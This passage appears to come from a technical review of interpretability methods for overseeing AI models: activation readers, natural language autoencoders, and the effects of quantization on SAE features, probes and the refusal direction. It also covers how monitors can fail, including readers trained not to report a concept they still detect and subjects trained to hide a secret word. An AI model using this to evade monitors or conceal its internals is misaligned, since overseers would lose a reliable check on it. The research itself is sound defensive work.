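Adapters can work only because separately trained models end up with partly similar representations. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2025) studied this similarity by comparing SAE features between models. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) covers learned maps from one model's representations to another's. *SAEVerbalizer* cites both papers as support for its adapters. It connects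 layers about a quarter of the way through each model because layers at similar relative depths tend to correspond.

Individual features seem to transfer fairly well. The 27B Gemma, reading the 4B model's features through an adapter, reached 81% of the agreement that the 4B model reached on its own features. When the 70B Llama read the 8B model's features, its rating from the judge was about 97% as high as that of the copy of the 8B model. Whole activations transfer much less well. For these, the 70B model's simulation scores were only 67% as high as those of the copy with low-rank training, and for differences between activations they were 61% as high. A whole activation mixes many features, and the adapter may distort the combination even if it translates each feature tolerably.

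*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* also measured how similarly the subject's features fire in different models on the same text. The correlation with Llama-3.1-8B was 0.94 for Llama-3-8B and 0.54 for the 70B model with its pre-trained adapter. It was practically zero for Qwen3-8B, but the two models could still share concepts, because nothing makes separately trained models store a concept along the same coordinates, and the Qwen measurement used no pre-trained adapter to align them. After training, Qwen still described the subject's SAE features nearly as well as the best readers.

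In nearly all of this evidence, the reader is larger than the subject. Overseeing a stronger model requires the opposite, and there appears to be no published test of an adapter from a large subject into a much smaller reader. The closest test used Llama-3.1-8B to read Gemma-2-9B's activations and had poor results, though the two models are nearly the same size and come from different developers.

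It is probably harder for a small model to read a larger model's activations than the reverse. Some of the larger model's features can have no counterpart in the smaller one, even when the two feature spaces are similar on average. A small reader also cannot have room for everything in a wider residual stream, a limit that a large reader need not face with a narrower one.

The models in *SAEVerbalizer* would allow a direct test. Someone could fit an adapter from the 27B model to the trained 4B reader, a size ratio of 0.15, and have the 4B model describe the 27B model's features. The 4B model's agreement with the reference labels could then be compared with the 27B model's, which was 50.6% at its earliest layer after training on 24,000 of its own features. Checking rare features separately would show whether the adapter loses them first.

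### Activation Oracles

A reader can also answer questions about what the subject is representing at a particular moment, instead of labelling a feature once. This is what *Activation Oracles* sets out to do. The team trained readers on about a million examples of three kinds:

- questions about a hidden instruction that the subject had received, such as what tone it was told to use
- yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a statement is true
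- predictions of the words before or after the tokens that the activations came from

The third kind needs no labels, so any text can supply more of it. Adding it improved most results even when the total number of examples stayed the same.

The readers were Qwen3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.3-70B and Claude Haiku 3.5, a light commercial model of undisclosed size. Each learned to read the activations of its own original version, so reader and subject were always the same size. Training took 10 GPU-hours for the 8B model and 90 GPU-hours on a somewhat newer GPU for the 70B model. A developer who can run a 70B subject could therefore also train a reader of that size, so saving compute is by itself a weak reason to use a smaller one.

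One test checked whether the reader could get information from the activations that was not in the prompt. The team trained copies of the subjects on facts about 100 invented people, including their favourite food and country of origin. They then gave each subject a prompt that contained only a person's name, and asked the reader about the facts. The open models got about 14% right after training, compared with 5% before, and Claude Haiku 3.5 got 35%. The subjects could answer over 80% of such questions when asked directly. The readers therefore recovered some of the facts but missed most of those the subjects could give, perhaps because the activations on a name alone don't contain all of them.

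### Vague and invented answers

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) describes three problems with these readers. They give vague answers that nobody could prove wrong, they invent specific details, and their successes can be misleading because of text inversion. This means that the reader reconstructs the subject's text from its activations and answers from that. Text inversion would defeat the purpose of a small reader, which would be using only its own understanding of the text, not the stronger model's.

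The team traced part of the problem to the training questions. Many probably couldn't be answered from the activations, and requiring an answer anyway trains a reader to guess. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split the subject's written reasoning in two and write questions about the second half that could not be answered from the text of the first half but might be answerable from its activations. They also trained on text written by the subject itself, supplied activations from five neighbouring layers, and doubled the injection strength.

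Together these changes raised an 8B reader's overall score from 0.244 to 0.435 on the team's own benchmark, where 0 is chance. Its score for concrete answers rose from 0.076 to 0.205. At first, the new questions led the reader to invent more details, because it made more specific claims. As the team added the other changes, its score for avoiding this rose from 68.8% to 84.6%. Bauer and colleagues still describe the gains in capability as marginal and say their readers frequently invent things.

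Some apparent failures come from how experimenters read the answers. The Qwen reader often outputs "No" regardless of the question. On a task about whether the subject was flattering the user, it was right only 50% of the time, but it gave "Yes" a higher probability for a true case than for a false one 83% of the time. More input also helps. When the question was why the subject was about to abandon a line of reasoning, the answers' rating rose from 1.26 out of 5 with one token's activation to 2.10 with activations from 50 tokens. Qwen3-8B scored lower than that when it read the text itself.

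A reader model can have faults that better questions would not reveal. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) found that training can teach a reader not to report a concept that remains detectable in the reader's own activations.

### Whether a reader knows when it is wrong

*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) tested four reader models on subject models that had each learned to hint at a secret word without saying it. The word was one of 20, so a random guess from the list would be right 5% of the time. Each reader started from the same weights as its subject.

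The team measured calibration, or how well a reader's confidence matches its accuracy. They sorted the answers into ten groups by confidence, then averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, weighting each group by its number of answers. A perfectly calibrated reader scores 0. Gemma-2-9B gave its confidence as 100% almost every time but was right only 21.7% of the time, so it scored 0.78.

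The table compares the reader's stated confidence with the share of its answers that agree when the experimenter asks it the same question 20 times.

| Reader | Correct in its own words | Correct when choosing from the 20 words | Error of stated confidence | Error of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 65% | 0.58 | 0.06 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 59% | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43% | 55% | 0.56 | 0.13 |
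| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 53% | 0.75 | 0.15 |

Stated confidence doesn't help separate right answers from wrong ones for any of the four models. Qwen3.6-27B was, on average, more confident when it was wrong than when it was right. Agreement between repeated answers works much better, and Bauer and colleagues found the same with an 8B reader. When they kept only answers that at least eight of ten samples agreed on, accuracy rose from 46.6% to 94.3%, but fewer than a fifth of the cases remained.

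All four readers do much better when they choose from a list of candidates, because most of their wrong answers are words such as "secret" or "password" that aren't on the list. They evidently extract more information from the activations than their open-ended answers show. But an auditor who doesn't know what a model is hiding can't provide such a list.

Qwen3-8B beat both 27B readers at choosing from the list and had the lowest error of agreement. On the other two measures, it was only slightly behind Gemma-3-27B. This suggests that a larger reader is not automatically more reliable, but it doesn't show that size is irrelevant, because each reader had a different subject and the team took activations from different depths. In a preliminary test, the choice of depth alone changed Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy from 6% to 41%.

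### Natural Language Autoencoders

Readers trained on labels can learn only what somebody has already worked out how to label. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this by training two models together. The verbalizer reads an activation h and writes a few paragraphs, z. The reconstructor reads only z and tries to produce the original activation. Both have the subject's architecture, although the reconstructor needs only the layers up to the one that h came from. Training minimises the average of

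‖h − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the reconstructor's output. Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders*, a summary for general readers, explains that a description counts as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction.

The two models could not learn this from scratch, because the verbalizer wrote nonsense when it first received an activation in place of a word. The team therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise the text leading up to each of many tokens, then trained the verbalizer to produce the summary from the activation and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary. After that, the verbalizer wrote several descriptions of each activation and learned to favour those from which the reconstructor could best rebuild it.

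The team measures success by the fraction of variance in the activations that the description explains. This is 1 minus the ratio of the reconstruction error to the error from always guessing the average activation. The fraction was about 0.3 to 0.4 after the summaries and reached 0.6 to 0.8 by the end, leaving 20% to 40% of the variance unexplained.

The subjects were Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, each with a verbalizer of the same size. The descriptions became more informative during training, though some gains were small. For example, accuracy with Opus 4.6 on one set of yes-or-no questions rose from 83% to 86%. Opus had the lowest reconstruction score (fraction of variance explained) but the best results on four of five such tests, so a higher score for a smaller subject doesn't mean its descriptions are better.

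Training does not directly reward true statements, and the descriptions contain many false ones. The rate of false claims about the subject's text stayed roughly flat throughout training. The false claims usually fit the theme of the text but get details wrong. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage never mentions. Claims that recur in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading for repeated themes. Deleting true claims harms the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but only on average, so the reconstructor is a weak check on any single claim.

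The team can check claims about the text by reading it, but it has no such reference for claims about what the subject is thinking, which are the ones an overseer would want. It tested some of these by editing a description, turning it back into an activation and inserting that into the subject. In one case, the subject, Opus 4.6, was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", and a description of its activations mentioned a rabbit. After the team changed the rabbit to a mouse, the subject switched to rhymes such as "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

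The method could in principle work with a small reader model because it needs no labels for the subject model's features. A small verbalizer and reconstructor could train on a large subject's activations through adapters, and the reconstruction error would measure how much information they lost overall. The error would be less informative about rare concepts, because it can stay low on average even when descriptions omit them.

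## What quantization does to the explainer and to the model explained

Quantization reduces the memory a model needs by storing each parameter with fewer bits, usually 8 or 4 instead of 16, without removing any parameters. Researchers may use a quantized model as the explainer or scorer, in which case rounding errors can make the labels or scores less accurate. They may also examine a quantized copy of the subject because the original does not fit on their hardware. They then hope that the labels also apply to the original, but rounding errors may have changed the internals that the labels describe.

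### How rounding works

The simplest method is round-to-nearest, which Kurtić, Marques and colleagues (2024), in *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?*, describe as follows. The software takes a group of weights, finds the smallest and the largest, and divides the range between them into equal steps. With b bits there are 2ᵇ possible values, so the size of a step is

s = (max − min) / (2ᵇ − 1)

The software stores each weight as the nearest whole number of steps above the group's minimum. To use the weight, it multiplies that number by the step size, s, and adds the minimum back. Suppose a group consists of the five weights below, which span a range of 0.75. At 4 bits there are 15 steps, so s is 0.75 / 15, or 0.05.

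| Original weight | Steps above the minimum | Stored number | Recovered weight | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.30 | 0 | 0 | −0.30 | 0 |
| −0.07 | 4.6 | 5 | −0.05 | +0.02 |
| 0.02 | 6.4 | 6 | 0.00 | −0.02 |
| 0.11 | 8.2 | 8 | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.45 | 15 | 15 | 0.45 | 0 |

The error is at most half a step, which is 0.025 here. At 8 bits there are 255 steps, and the largest possible error falls to about 0.0015. A single large weight increases the possible error for its whole group. If the last weight were 1.20 instead of 0.45, the step would double to 0.1, and the other weights could be off by as much as 0.05. Practical 4-bit methods therefore give each small group of weights its own scale. Kurtić and colleagues used groups of 128.

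Several common methods improve on plain rounding:

- GPTQ adjusts the remaining weights to make up for each rounding error, using sample text to measure the effect.
- AWQ uses sample text to find the weights that multiply large activations, and protects those.
- bitsandbytes, a software library, offers an 8-bit format and a 4-bit one called NF4, whose values lie closer together near zero, where most weights are.
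- SmoothQuant makes it easier to store activations in 8 bits as well as weights.

A parameter takes two bytes at 16 bits and half a byte at 4 bits, so quantizing from 16 bits to 4 shrinks a 70-billion-parameter model from 140 gigabytes to 35, and an 8-billion-parameter model from 16 gigabytes to 4. The quantization scales and the model's working memory add somewhat to these figures. EleutherAI ran its quantized 70B Llama 3 on one A6000, a workstation card with 48 gigabytes, while the 16-bit original would have needed at least three of these cards.

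Many teams therefore choose between a quantized large explainer and a small one at full precision. The 4-bit 70B model still needs about twice the memory of the 16-bit 8B model, and it runs more slowly because it does nearly nine times as many multiplications per token. Quantized mid-sized models are closer to the 8B model in memory use. Willison's quantized copy of Qwen3.6-27B, for example, takes up almost the same space as an 8B model at 16 bits.

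### A quantized explainer

Much of the evidence on explainers comes from quantized ones. Paulo and colleagues used a 4-bit Llama 3.1 70B as both explainer and scorer when they compared prompts, example passages and SAEs. In their comparison of explainer sizes, the 70B model did about as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet on features of Gemma 2 9B. They don't state its precision there, but its scores match those from the 4-bit experiments, so it was probably also a 4-bit model. The 70B explainer in *FADE* also ran at 4 bits, and it still beat the 8B explainer on all three measures.

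These results show that a 4-bit 70B explainer can beat an 8B one, but not how much better the 70B model would have done at 16 bits. The 4-bit model nearly tied with Claude, so there is little sign that quantization hurt its performance, but a test that cannot distinguish those two models might also miss a difference between 4 and 16 bits. EleutherAI suspected that quantization made some descriptions vague but did not test this.

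Nobody appears to have published a comparison of the same explainer at several bit widths, so the best substitute is evidence on the abilities an explainer needs. Kurtić and colleagues ran over 500,000 evaluations of Llama 3.1 models at different precisions. The table compares the 16-bit originals with 4-bit copies made with GPTQ. The first score averages seven tests of knowledge and reasoning. The others measure how well the model follows explicit instructions, how well it uses inputs of 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, and how often a judge model prefers its answers on difficult requests.

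| Llama 3.1 model | Memory for weights | Knowledge and reasoning | Following instructions | Long inputs | Difficult requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, 4-bit | 4 GB | 73.1 | 76.3 | 81.1 | 24.0 |
| 8B, 16-bit | 16 GB | 74.1 | 77.8 | 82.8 | 25.8 |
| 70B, 4-bit | 35 GB | 84.0 | 85.7 | 82.2 | 56.3 |
| 70B, 16-bit | 140 GB | 84.4 | 86.4 | 83.3 | 57.0 |

On following instructions, the 16-bit 70B model scores 8.6 points higher than the 16-bit 8B model, and the 4-bit 70B model scores 7.9 points higher. On difficult requests, the 4-bit model keeps almost all of the 16-bit 70B model's lead. If writing descriptions depends on the same abilities, a 4-bit 70B explainer should clearly beat a 16-bit 8B one, as it seems to have done in practice.

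The exception is long inputs, where the 4-bit 70B model scores slightly below the 16-bit 8B model because the two score almost the same before quantization, which lowers the 70B model's score by 1.1 points. This could matter for agents, whose runs can exceed 60,000 tokens, but it hardly matters for one-shot descriptions, since 40 passages of 32 tokens total only 1,280 tokens.

Kurtić and colleagues also found that the larger quantized models' answers stayed close to the originals in word choice and sentence structure, while the smaller models' answers varied more in structure but kept the meaning. Since rewording alone can change a description's fuzzing score, a quantized 8B explainer might score differently on individual features even if its descriptions were just as accurate.

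The closest evidence on explanations themselves comes from *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026), which tested six models with three quantization methods. The models explained their own answers in words, or changed an input so that their answer would be different. Quantization generally lowered the quality of these explanations moderately, by up to 4.4%. The figure may not hold for feature descriptions, which, unlike these explanations, require the model to find a pattern in 40 passages. The study also found that a judge model did not fully detect the effect of quantization. An experimenter who compares 16-bit and 4-bit explainers should therefore test their descriptions against the subject model's activations rather than rely on a judge model.

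### When the average hides the damage

Quantization can change many individual answers while leaving the average score almost the same. Suppose a scorer gets 76 of 100 yes-or-no answers right at 16 bits, and its 4-bit copy also gets 76 right. If the two make their 24 mistakes on different questions, they disagree on 48 answers. Such changes largely cancel out when researchers compare two explainers over hundreds of features, but they matter much more to an auditor who relies on the score of a single description.

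Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Through a Compressed Lens* that quantization affects factual recall unevenly. Quantizing Qwen2.5-7B to 4 bits with bitsandbytes lowered its overall accuracy from 63.3% to 60.7%, but accuracy fell from 39% to 32% on questions about who a person's mother is and rose from 44% to 46% on questions about which instrument a person plays. Recall tended to suffer most where the original model was already unreliable. A quantized explainer may likewise do well on familiar patterns but lose some of the specialist knowledge it needs to recognise, say, the names of minor chemical compounds.

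A particular quantized file can also be faulty. A published 4-bit GPTQ copy of Qwen2.5-14B scored only 25.2% on the recall test, compared with 73.1% for the original and about 70% for two other 4-bit copies. On another test from Wang and colleagues, which required connecting two facts, the same file scored 23.3% and the original 24.7%, so someone who ran only that test would have missed the problem. Anyone planning to use a quantized explainer on millions of features should first test that exact file on a few hundred whose descriptions they have already scored.

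### A quantized scorer

Detection scoring is close to ordinary text classification. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (Singh and Sajjad, 2025) tested 8-bit and 4-bit copies of several models on five datasets with one-word answers. Accuracy usually fell by 1% to 4%. But the 4-bit Llama-2-7B lost 14% when judging whether comments were toxic, and an 8-bit copy of Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model, lost 17% when judging whether film reviews were positive. The 4-bit Phi-2 had no such drop, so more bits do not guarantee a better scorer. These models are older and smaller than the 70B scorer, and quantization may affect them more.

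Quantization may also weaken simulators, because the all-at-once method depends on the model's probabilities. Singh and Sajjad found that 4-bit models were often slightly less confident, and in one case 13% less. This would lower the simulation score if the loss of confidence were uneven, for example if the simulator became unsure only about tokens whose meaning depends on context. Shrinking every predicted activation by the same proportion would not affect the score.

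As with scorer size, the simplest precaution is to use one scorer at one precision throughout a comparison. A calibration test would take little compute. Someone could score the same 500 descriptions with Llama 3.1 70B at 16, 8 and 4 bits, then swap the explainers while keeping the scorer fixed, as Paulo and colleagues did for model size.

### How rounding changes a feature of the subject

Quantizing the subject raises a different problem, because it changes the activations that the description is about. Let x be the original model's activation on a token, and let x + δ be the quantized copy's activation on the same token. The error δ combines the effects of rounding in all the earlier layers and differs from token to token. If both models use the same SAE, the value of feature i in the copy, before the ReLU step, is

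eᵢ · (x + δ) + bᵢ = (eᵢ · x + bᵢ) + eᵢ · δ

Here eᵢ is the feature's row in the encoder, bᵢ is its offset, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Rounding therefore shifts the feature's value by eᵢ · δ.

Suppose a feature responds to "stop" after a negative word, strongly after "don't" and weakly after "never". In a toy model with three dimensions, let eᵢ be (1, 2, −2), bᵢ be −3, and δ be (−0.2, −0.1, 0.2) in both cases. The shift is then −0.2 − 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.8.

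| Text | x | Value in the original | Value in the copy | Activation in the copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "don't stop" | (5, 2, −1) | 8 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| "never stop" | (2, 1, 0.2) | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0 |

The strong activation barely changes, but the weak one disappears. An explainer given only the copy's activations would not receive the "never stop" passages and might produce the label "'stop' directly after 'don't'", which is accurate for the copy but too narrow for the original. An error with the opposite sign could activate the feature where it is zero in the original, making the label too broad.

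The effect can be more abrupt in practice. The Gemma Scope SAEs use a function called JumpReLU (Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili, 2025, *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*), which outputs zero until a feature's value passes a learned threshold, then outputs the full value. With a threshold of 2, a shift of −0.8 would take an activation of 2.3 to 0 instead of 1.5.

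### How many features survive

*Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (Duan, 2026) measured how quantization affects sparse autoencoder (SAE) features in Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B. Duan ran the same text through each original model and through copies rounded to between 8 and 4 bits, then used the SAE trained on the original to read the activations of both. Keeping the SAE fixed matters because separately trained SAEs learn different features.

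For each feature, Duan calculated the correlation between its activations in the original and in the copy, over about 200,000 tokens for Pythia and 500,000 for Gemma. A feature "survived" if its correlation was above 0.9 and was "damaged" if its correlation was below 0.5.

| Bits | Pythia-70M, mean correlation | Survived | Damaged | Gemma 2 2B, mean correlation | Survived | Damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
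| 8 | 0.98 | 98% | 0% | 0.97 | 99% | 0% |
| 7 | 0.96 | 86% | 0% | 0.94 | 81% | 0% |
| 6 | 0.89 | 62% | 1% | 0.89 | 51% | 0% |
| 5 | 0.78 | 38% | 13% | 0.76 | 28% | 6% |
| 4 | 0.58 | 15% | 38% | 0.49 | 12% | 55% |

Almost every feature survives quantization to 8 bits. At 6 bits, many change somewhat, but very few lose most of their resemblance to the original. At 4 bits, few features survive.

Duan did not score any text labels on the copies, but the effect on labels can be roughly estimated with the multiplication used earlier for weak simulators. If a label has a simulation score of 0.30 on the copy, about the median that Paulo and colleagues found for Gemma 2 9B, and its errors are unrelated to the rounding errors, then Gemma's mean correlations give an expected score on the original of 0.30 × 0.97, or 0.29, at 8 bits, 0.27 at 6 bits and 0.15 at 4 bits. So at 6 bits or more, the label's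 own inaccuracy lowers the score much more than quantization does. The 51% survival rate at 6 bits is therefore less of a concern for anyone who only wants a short description.

The 4-bit results are probably too pessimistic for the quantized models people use. Duan applied plain rounding, with one scale for each output channel, which usually covers thousands of weights. The resulting 4-bit copies were poor language models. Their perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, rose by 371% for Pythia and 46% for Gemma. By contrast, the 4-bit GPTQ models that Kurtić and colleagues tested lost only about 1% of their accuracy. No one seems to have published the same feature test on copies made with GPTQ, AWQ or NF4.

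Duan's main claim is that perplexity can miss damage to features. At 7 bits, Gemma's perplexity improved by 5.6% even though 19% of its features did not survive. The claim is sound in general, since a single measure of output cannot track thousands of features. But the original Gemma had a perplexity of 459 on the Wikipedia articles Duan used, or 46 with more context, and both are very high for a model of this kind. Something in the set-up may have kept the model from working normally, so the improvement is weak evidence for the claim, and the Gemma feature results may be affected as well.

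### Which features are fragile

A feature's peak activation is the best single predictor of whether it survives. Among the quarter of Gemma features with the lowest peaks, 5% survived at 6 bits, compared with 92% of the quarter with the highest. For Pythia, the figures were 13% and 96%. As the worked example suggests, the same shift matters less to a larger activation. Duan predicted quite accurately which features would survive, using four simple statistics from the original model.

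Rare features were not especially fragile once Duan accounted for activation strength. This is encouraging for auditors, who may be looking for something that seldom occurs. However, the study included only features that fire on more than one token in a thousand, which excludes 83% of the Pythia dictionary and 56% of the Gemma one. A feature for a rare and dangerous behaviour could easily be among those excluded.

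Feature survival depends at least as much on the layer as on the number of bits, so the rate in one layer is a poor guide to the rate in another. In Pythia-70M at 6 bits, 99.95% of the features in one layer survived, but only 62% did two layers later. At 5 bits, the rates were 95% and 38%. Errors build up across rounded layers, but two extra layers seem too few to explain such a large difference. The two layers also have different SAEs, whose features may differ in strength.

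Features that are fragile under rounding appear to be fragile under other kinds of compression too. Duan compared 6-bit rounding with pruning, which sets the smallest weights to zero, at settings where both raised perplexity by about the same amount. In both models, the damage the two methods did to individual features had a rank correlation of 0.98. A feature's vulnerability therefore seems to depend mostly on the feature and less on how the error arises. If this also holds for GPTQ and AWQ, they would damage fewer features than plain rounding but still tend to damage the fragile ones first.

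### Probes, directions and neurons

Linear probes survive quantization far better than the SAE features in Duan's test. A probe is a classifier that takes a weighted sum of an activation's values, using fixed weights learned from labelled examples, to recognise something such as a harmful request. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes for four such tasks on Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then applied them unchanged to quantized copies. The copies were made with practical methods, including 8-bit and NF4 bitsandbytes for both models and GPTQ and AWQ for Qwen.

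The study measured the chance that a probe ranks a positive example above a negative one. Across 840 combinations of model, task, layer, method and training sample, quantization lowered this chance by a median of 0.002 to 0.006, depending on the type of quantization. Only 1.9% of the combinations lost 0.05 or more, and no probe became unusable by the study's standard. Fine-tuning did much more harm, with losses of at least 0.05 in 43% of cases, or 54% when the fine-tuning was done on an NF4 copy. Many quantized models that people share online have also had further training, and these results don't support applying the original model's labels to them.

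Better quantization methods may explain much of the contrast between probes and SAE features, but the tasks also differ. A probe detects a broad distinction that developers chose in advance and that usually has a strong signal, and its score depends only on how it ranks the examples. An SAE feature may be weak, and its activation is zero below a threshold. The good results for probes therefore make it more likely that prominent SAE features survive in practical 4-bit copies, but they do not show that most features do.

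*Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (Varshney, 2026) looks at one direction, the refusal direction, in more detail. This is the difference between a model's average activation on harmful requests and its average on harmless ones. Varshney calculated it in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and its quantized copies, using 89 requests of each kind. The cosine similarity to the original model's direction was 0.9999 at 8 bits and 0.965 at 4 bits.

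Even 0.965 sounds like close agreement, but it needs a comparison. Two estimates of the same direction in the same model also differ if they come from different requests. Their expected similarity, when each uses half the requests, is about

1 / (1 + 4/κ), where κ = n ρ² / d

Here n is the number of requests of each kind, d is the number of dimensions, and ρ is the distance between the two averages divided by the typical spread of activations along one dimension. With n = 89, d = 1,536 and ρ = 61.3, κ is about 218 and the expected similarity is 0.982. When Varshney repeatedly split the requests in half within the 4-bit copy, the halves had an average similarity of 0.980, with a standard deviation of 0.005. The observed 0.965 is three standard deviations lower, so the rounding did change the direction, which was about 15 degrees from the original estimate. At 8 bits the test detected no change,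 though it could have missed a small one.

*Steering Under Compression* (2026) reports similar figures for steering vectors, which are directions that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Vectors from quantized copies had a cosine similarity to the originals of 0.989 to 0.998 at 8 bits and 0.945 to 0.990 in NF4. Llama had the lowest NF4 similarities and Gemma the highest. By Varshney's argument, we would need to know how closely two estimates from the same model agree to tell how much of the gap comes from rounding.

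The neuron studies are reassuring but less informative. Singh and Sajjad counted "dead" neurons, whose activations stay near zero on a whole dataset. In the first layer of Phi-2, 21.5% were dead at 16, 8 and 4 bits, and the count changed very little in the other models too. But the remaining neurons could still respond to different text after quantization. The number of neurons that strongly influenced the answers to one set of questions fell from 1,487 to 1,113 in Mistral-7B at 4 bits and rose from 966 to 1,104 in Phi-2.

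Wang and colleagues measured how much individual neurons raised the probability of a correct answer. They used the contribution of the 300th most influential neuron in each original model as a threshold, then counted how many neurons in the quantized copies reached it. Fewer did, and the drop was largest in the last layers. In Qwen2.5-7B, each layer's total contribution also dropped most in the final two layers, but in Llama3-8B it dropped in the middle and later layers and rose at the end. A neuron in the quantized copy could respond to the same text as before but have a weaker effect on the output, so labels that describe a neuron's effect may need more checking than labels that describe which text activates it.

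It is also unclear whether larger subjects tolerate quantization better. Wang and colleagues conclude that smaller models in a family lose more, but their 4-bit bitsandbytes copies of Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B lost 2.5 and 2.8 percentage points of recall, a negligible difference. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) argues the opposite, that compression hurts more as models grow. The SAE results come from subjects of 70 million and about 2 billion parameters, so applying them to a 70B subject requires extrapolating.

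### Which labels carry over, and how to check

Labels from an 8-bit copy can probably be applied to the original without rechecking. Nearly all the features survived at 8 bits under plain rounding, the refusal direction did not detectably move, and probes kept working. Labels from a 4-bit copy are better treated as hypotheses. They are most trustworthy for features with high peak activations, especially in early layers, and for broad distinctions of the kind that probes detect. They are least trustworthy for weak features and for details that depend on weak activations, such as whether a feature responds to "never stop" as well as "don't stop".

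Findings that a feature is absent carry over least reliably from a 4-bit copy to the original model. If no feature in the copy fires on a certain kind of request, one in the original might still fire weakly. An auditor who searched only the copy would have no label to re-examine and no reason to suspect that a feature was missing.

To check the labels, a team can run the same text through the original model and its quantized copy, apply the same SAE to each, and compare the results feature by feature. Duan's method avoids storing all the activations by keeping five running totals for each feature, which are enough to calculate the correlation at the end. The original has to run over the text only once, on rented hardware if necessary, and the team can do the rest of its work on the copy.

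The correlation alone can miss a change, as the example of "don't stop" shows. There the rounding lowered both values by 0.8. If it did the same on every token, the correlation before the ReLU step would be a perfect 1, but the feature would still fall silent on "never stop". Varshney recommends fitting a straight line as well:

value in the copy = α + β × value in the original

An α far from 0 means the values have shifted, and a β well below 1 means the signal has weakened. In Varshney's simulated data, a shift didn't change how a probe ranked examples, but it cut the probe's accuracy at a fixed threshold from 73.5% to 55.0%. Choosing a new threshold recovered 91% of the accuracy lost to a large shift, but only 17% to 37% of the loss when the signal weakened relative to the noise. A shifted SAE feature might likewise need only a new threshold and could keep its label, while a feature whose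 signal can no longer be distinguished from the noise needs either a new description or no description.

The most direct check is to score the copy's labels on the original's activations, using the same scorer and passages, and compare the results with the scores on the copy. None of these studies did this. The passages should include weak activations, where labels based on the copy are most likely to fail. A team could limit the check to features with a low correlation or a large shift, and add a random sample of the rest to confirm that their labels carry over.

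An auditor who cannot run the original model could use an 8-bit copy as the reference. A 70B model takes 70 gigabytes at 8 bits, which fits on a single 80-gigabyte card with little room to spare. If a feature behaves the same way at 4 bits and at 8, it probably does so at 16 as well, provided that 8-bit copies of large models are as faithful as those of the small models tested so far. When the public only uses a quantized version, the labels should describe that version, and labels made from the original need to be checked against it.

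## What the scores can miss

A description can score well and still be wrong. On the usual tests, an 8B explainer's improvement over a random description is about four-fifths as large as a 70B explainer's. But if the tests reward vague descriptions, the 8B model could get most of that improvement while missing the details an auditor needs.

### Why scores fell for larger subjects

The scores that Bills and colleagues measured fell steeply as the subject model grew, and Atkinson and Feucht note that they were also lower for neurons in deeper layers. Scores may fall with model size because larger models use harder concepts, because their neurons mix more concepts together, or because GPT-4 was too weak an explainer. The reason matters for oversight because better units of analysis could solve the problem of mixed neurons, but harder concepts would put small explainers at a growing disadvantage.

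One of OpenAI's experiments suggests that mixed neurons contribute to the low scores. The team started with a random direction in activation space, had the explainer describe it and the simulator predict its activations, and then adjusted the direction so that its true activations matched the predictions more closely. After repeated rounds, directions in layer 10 had an average simulation score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for that layer's neurons. Both averages come from the same layer of the same model, so the layer's depth cannot be the whole reason for the neurons' low scores. But the search selects for high scores, so it shows only that the layer contains some directions that are easy to describe.

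SAEs offer a fairer test because descriptions play no part in their training. Paulo and colleagues used the same 4-bit Llama 3.1 70B to explain and score both neurons and SAE features in two subject models, each five to six times the size of GPT-2 XL. They counted only the 32 most active neurons on each token, which makes neurons easier to describe. The table gives median scores.

| | Fuzzing, Gemma 2 9B | Detection, Gemma 2 9B | Fuzzing, Llama 3.1 8B | Detection, Llama 3.1 8B |
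|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| SAE features | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.83 |

Llama's neurons score close to the 0.51 that a random description gets, so they are nearly impossible to describe this way, while features from the same model score well. In Gemma, features in the earliest layers scored somewhat lower, and scores stayed roughly constant in deeper layers. Mixed neurons were therefore probably a large part of the problem in 2023.

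Harder concepts could still play a part, because these averages cover only the features the SAE has found. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, found that larger models in the GPT-4 family need larger dictionaries to reach the same reconstruction error. When they replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with the output of a 16-million-feature SAE, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute. If the SAE misses the hardest concepts, feature scores could stay high as subject models grow, even though the explanations cover less of what matters.

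A high score also doesn't prove that a feature is one of the subject's own concepts. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares trained SAEs with baselines that fix feature directions or activation patterns at random values. The baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the trained SAEs, and 0.73 for causal editing, compared with 0.72. The scores can detect complete nonsense, since Paulo and colleagues measured a fuzzing score of only 0.55 for an SAE with entirely random weights. But a feature can score well just by matching a describable pattern in the text, whether or not the subject uses that pattern.

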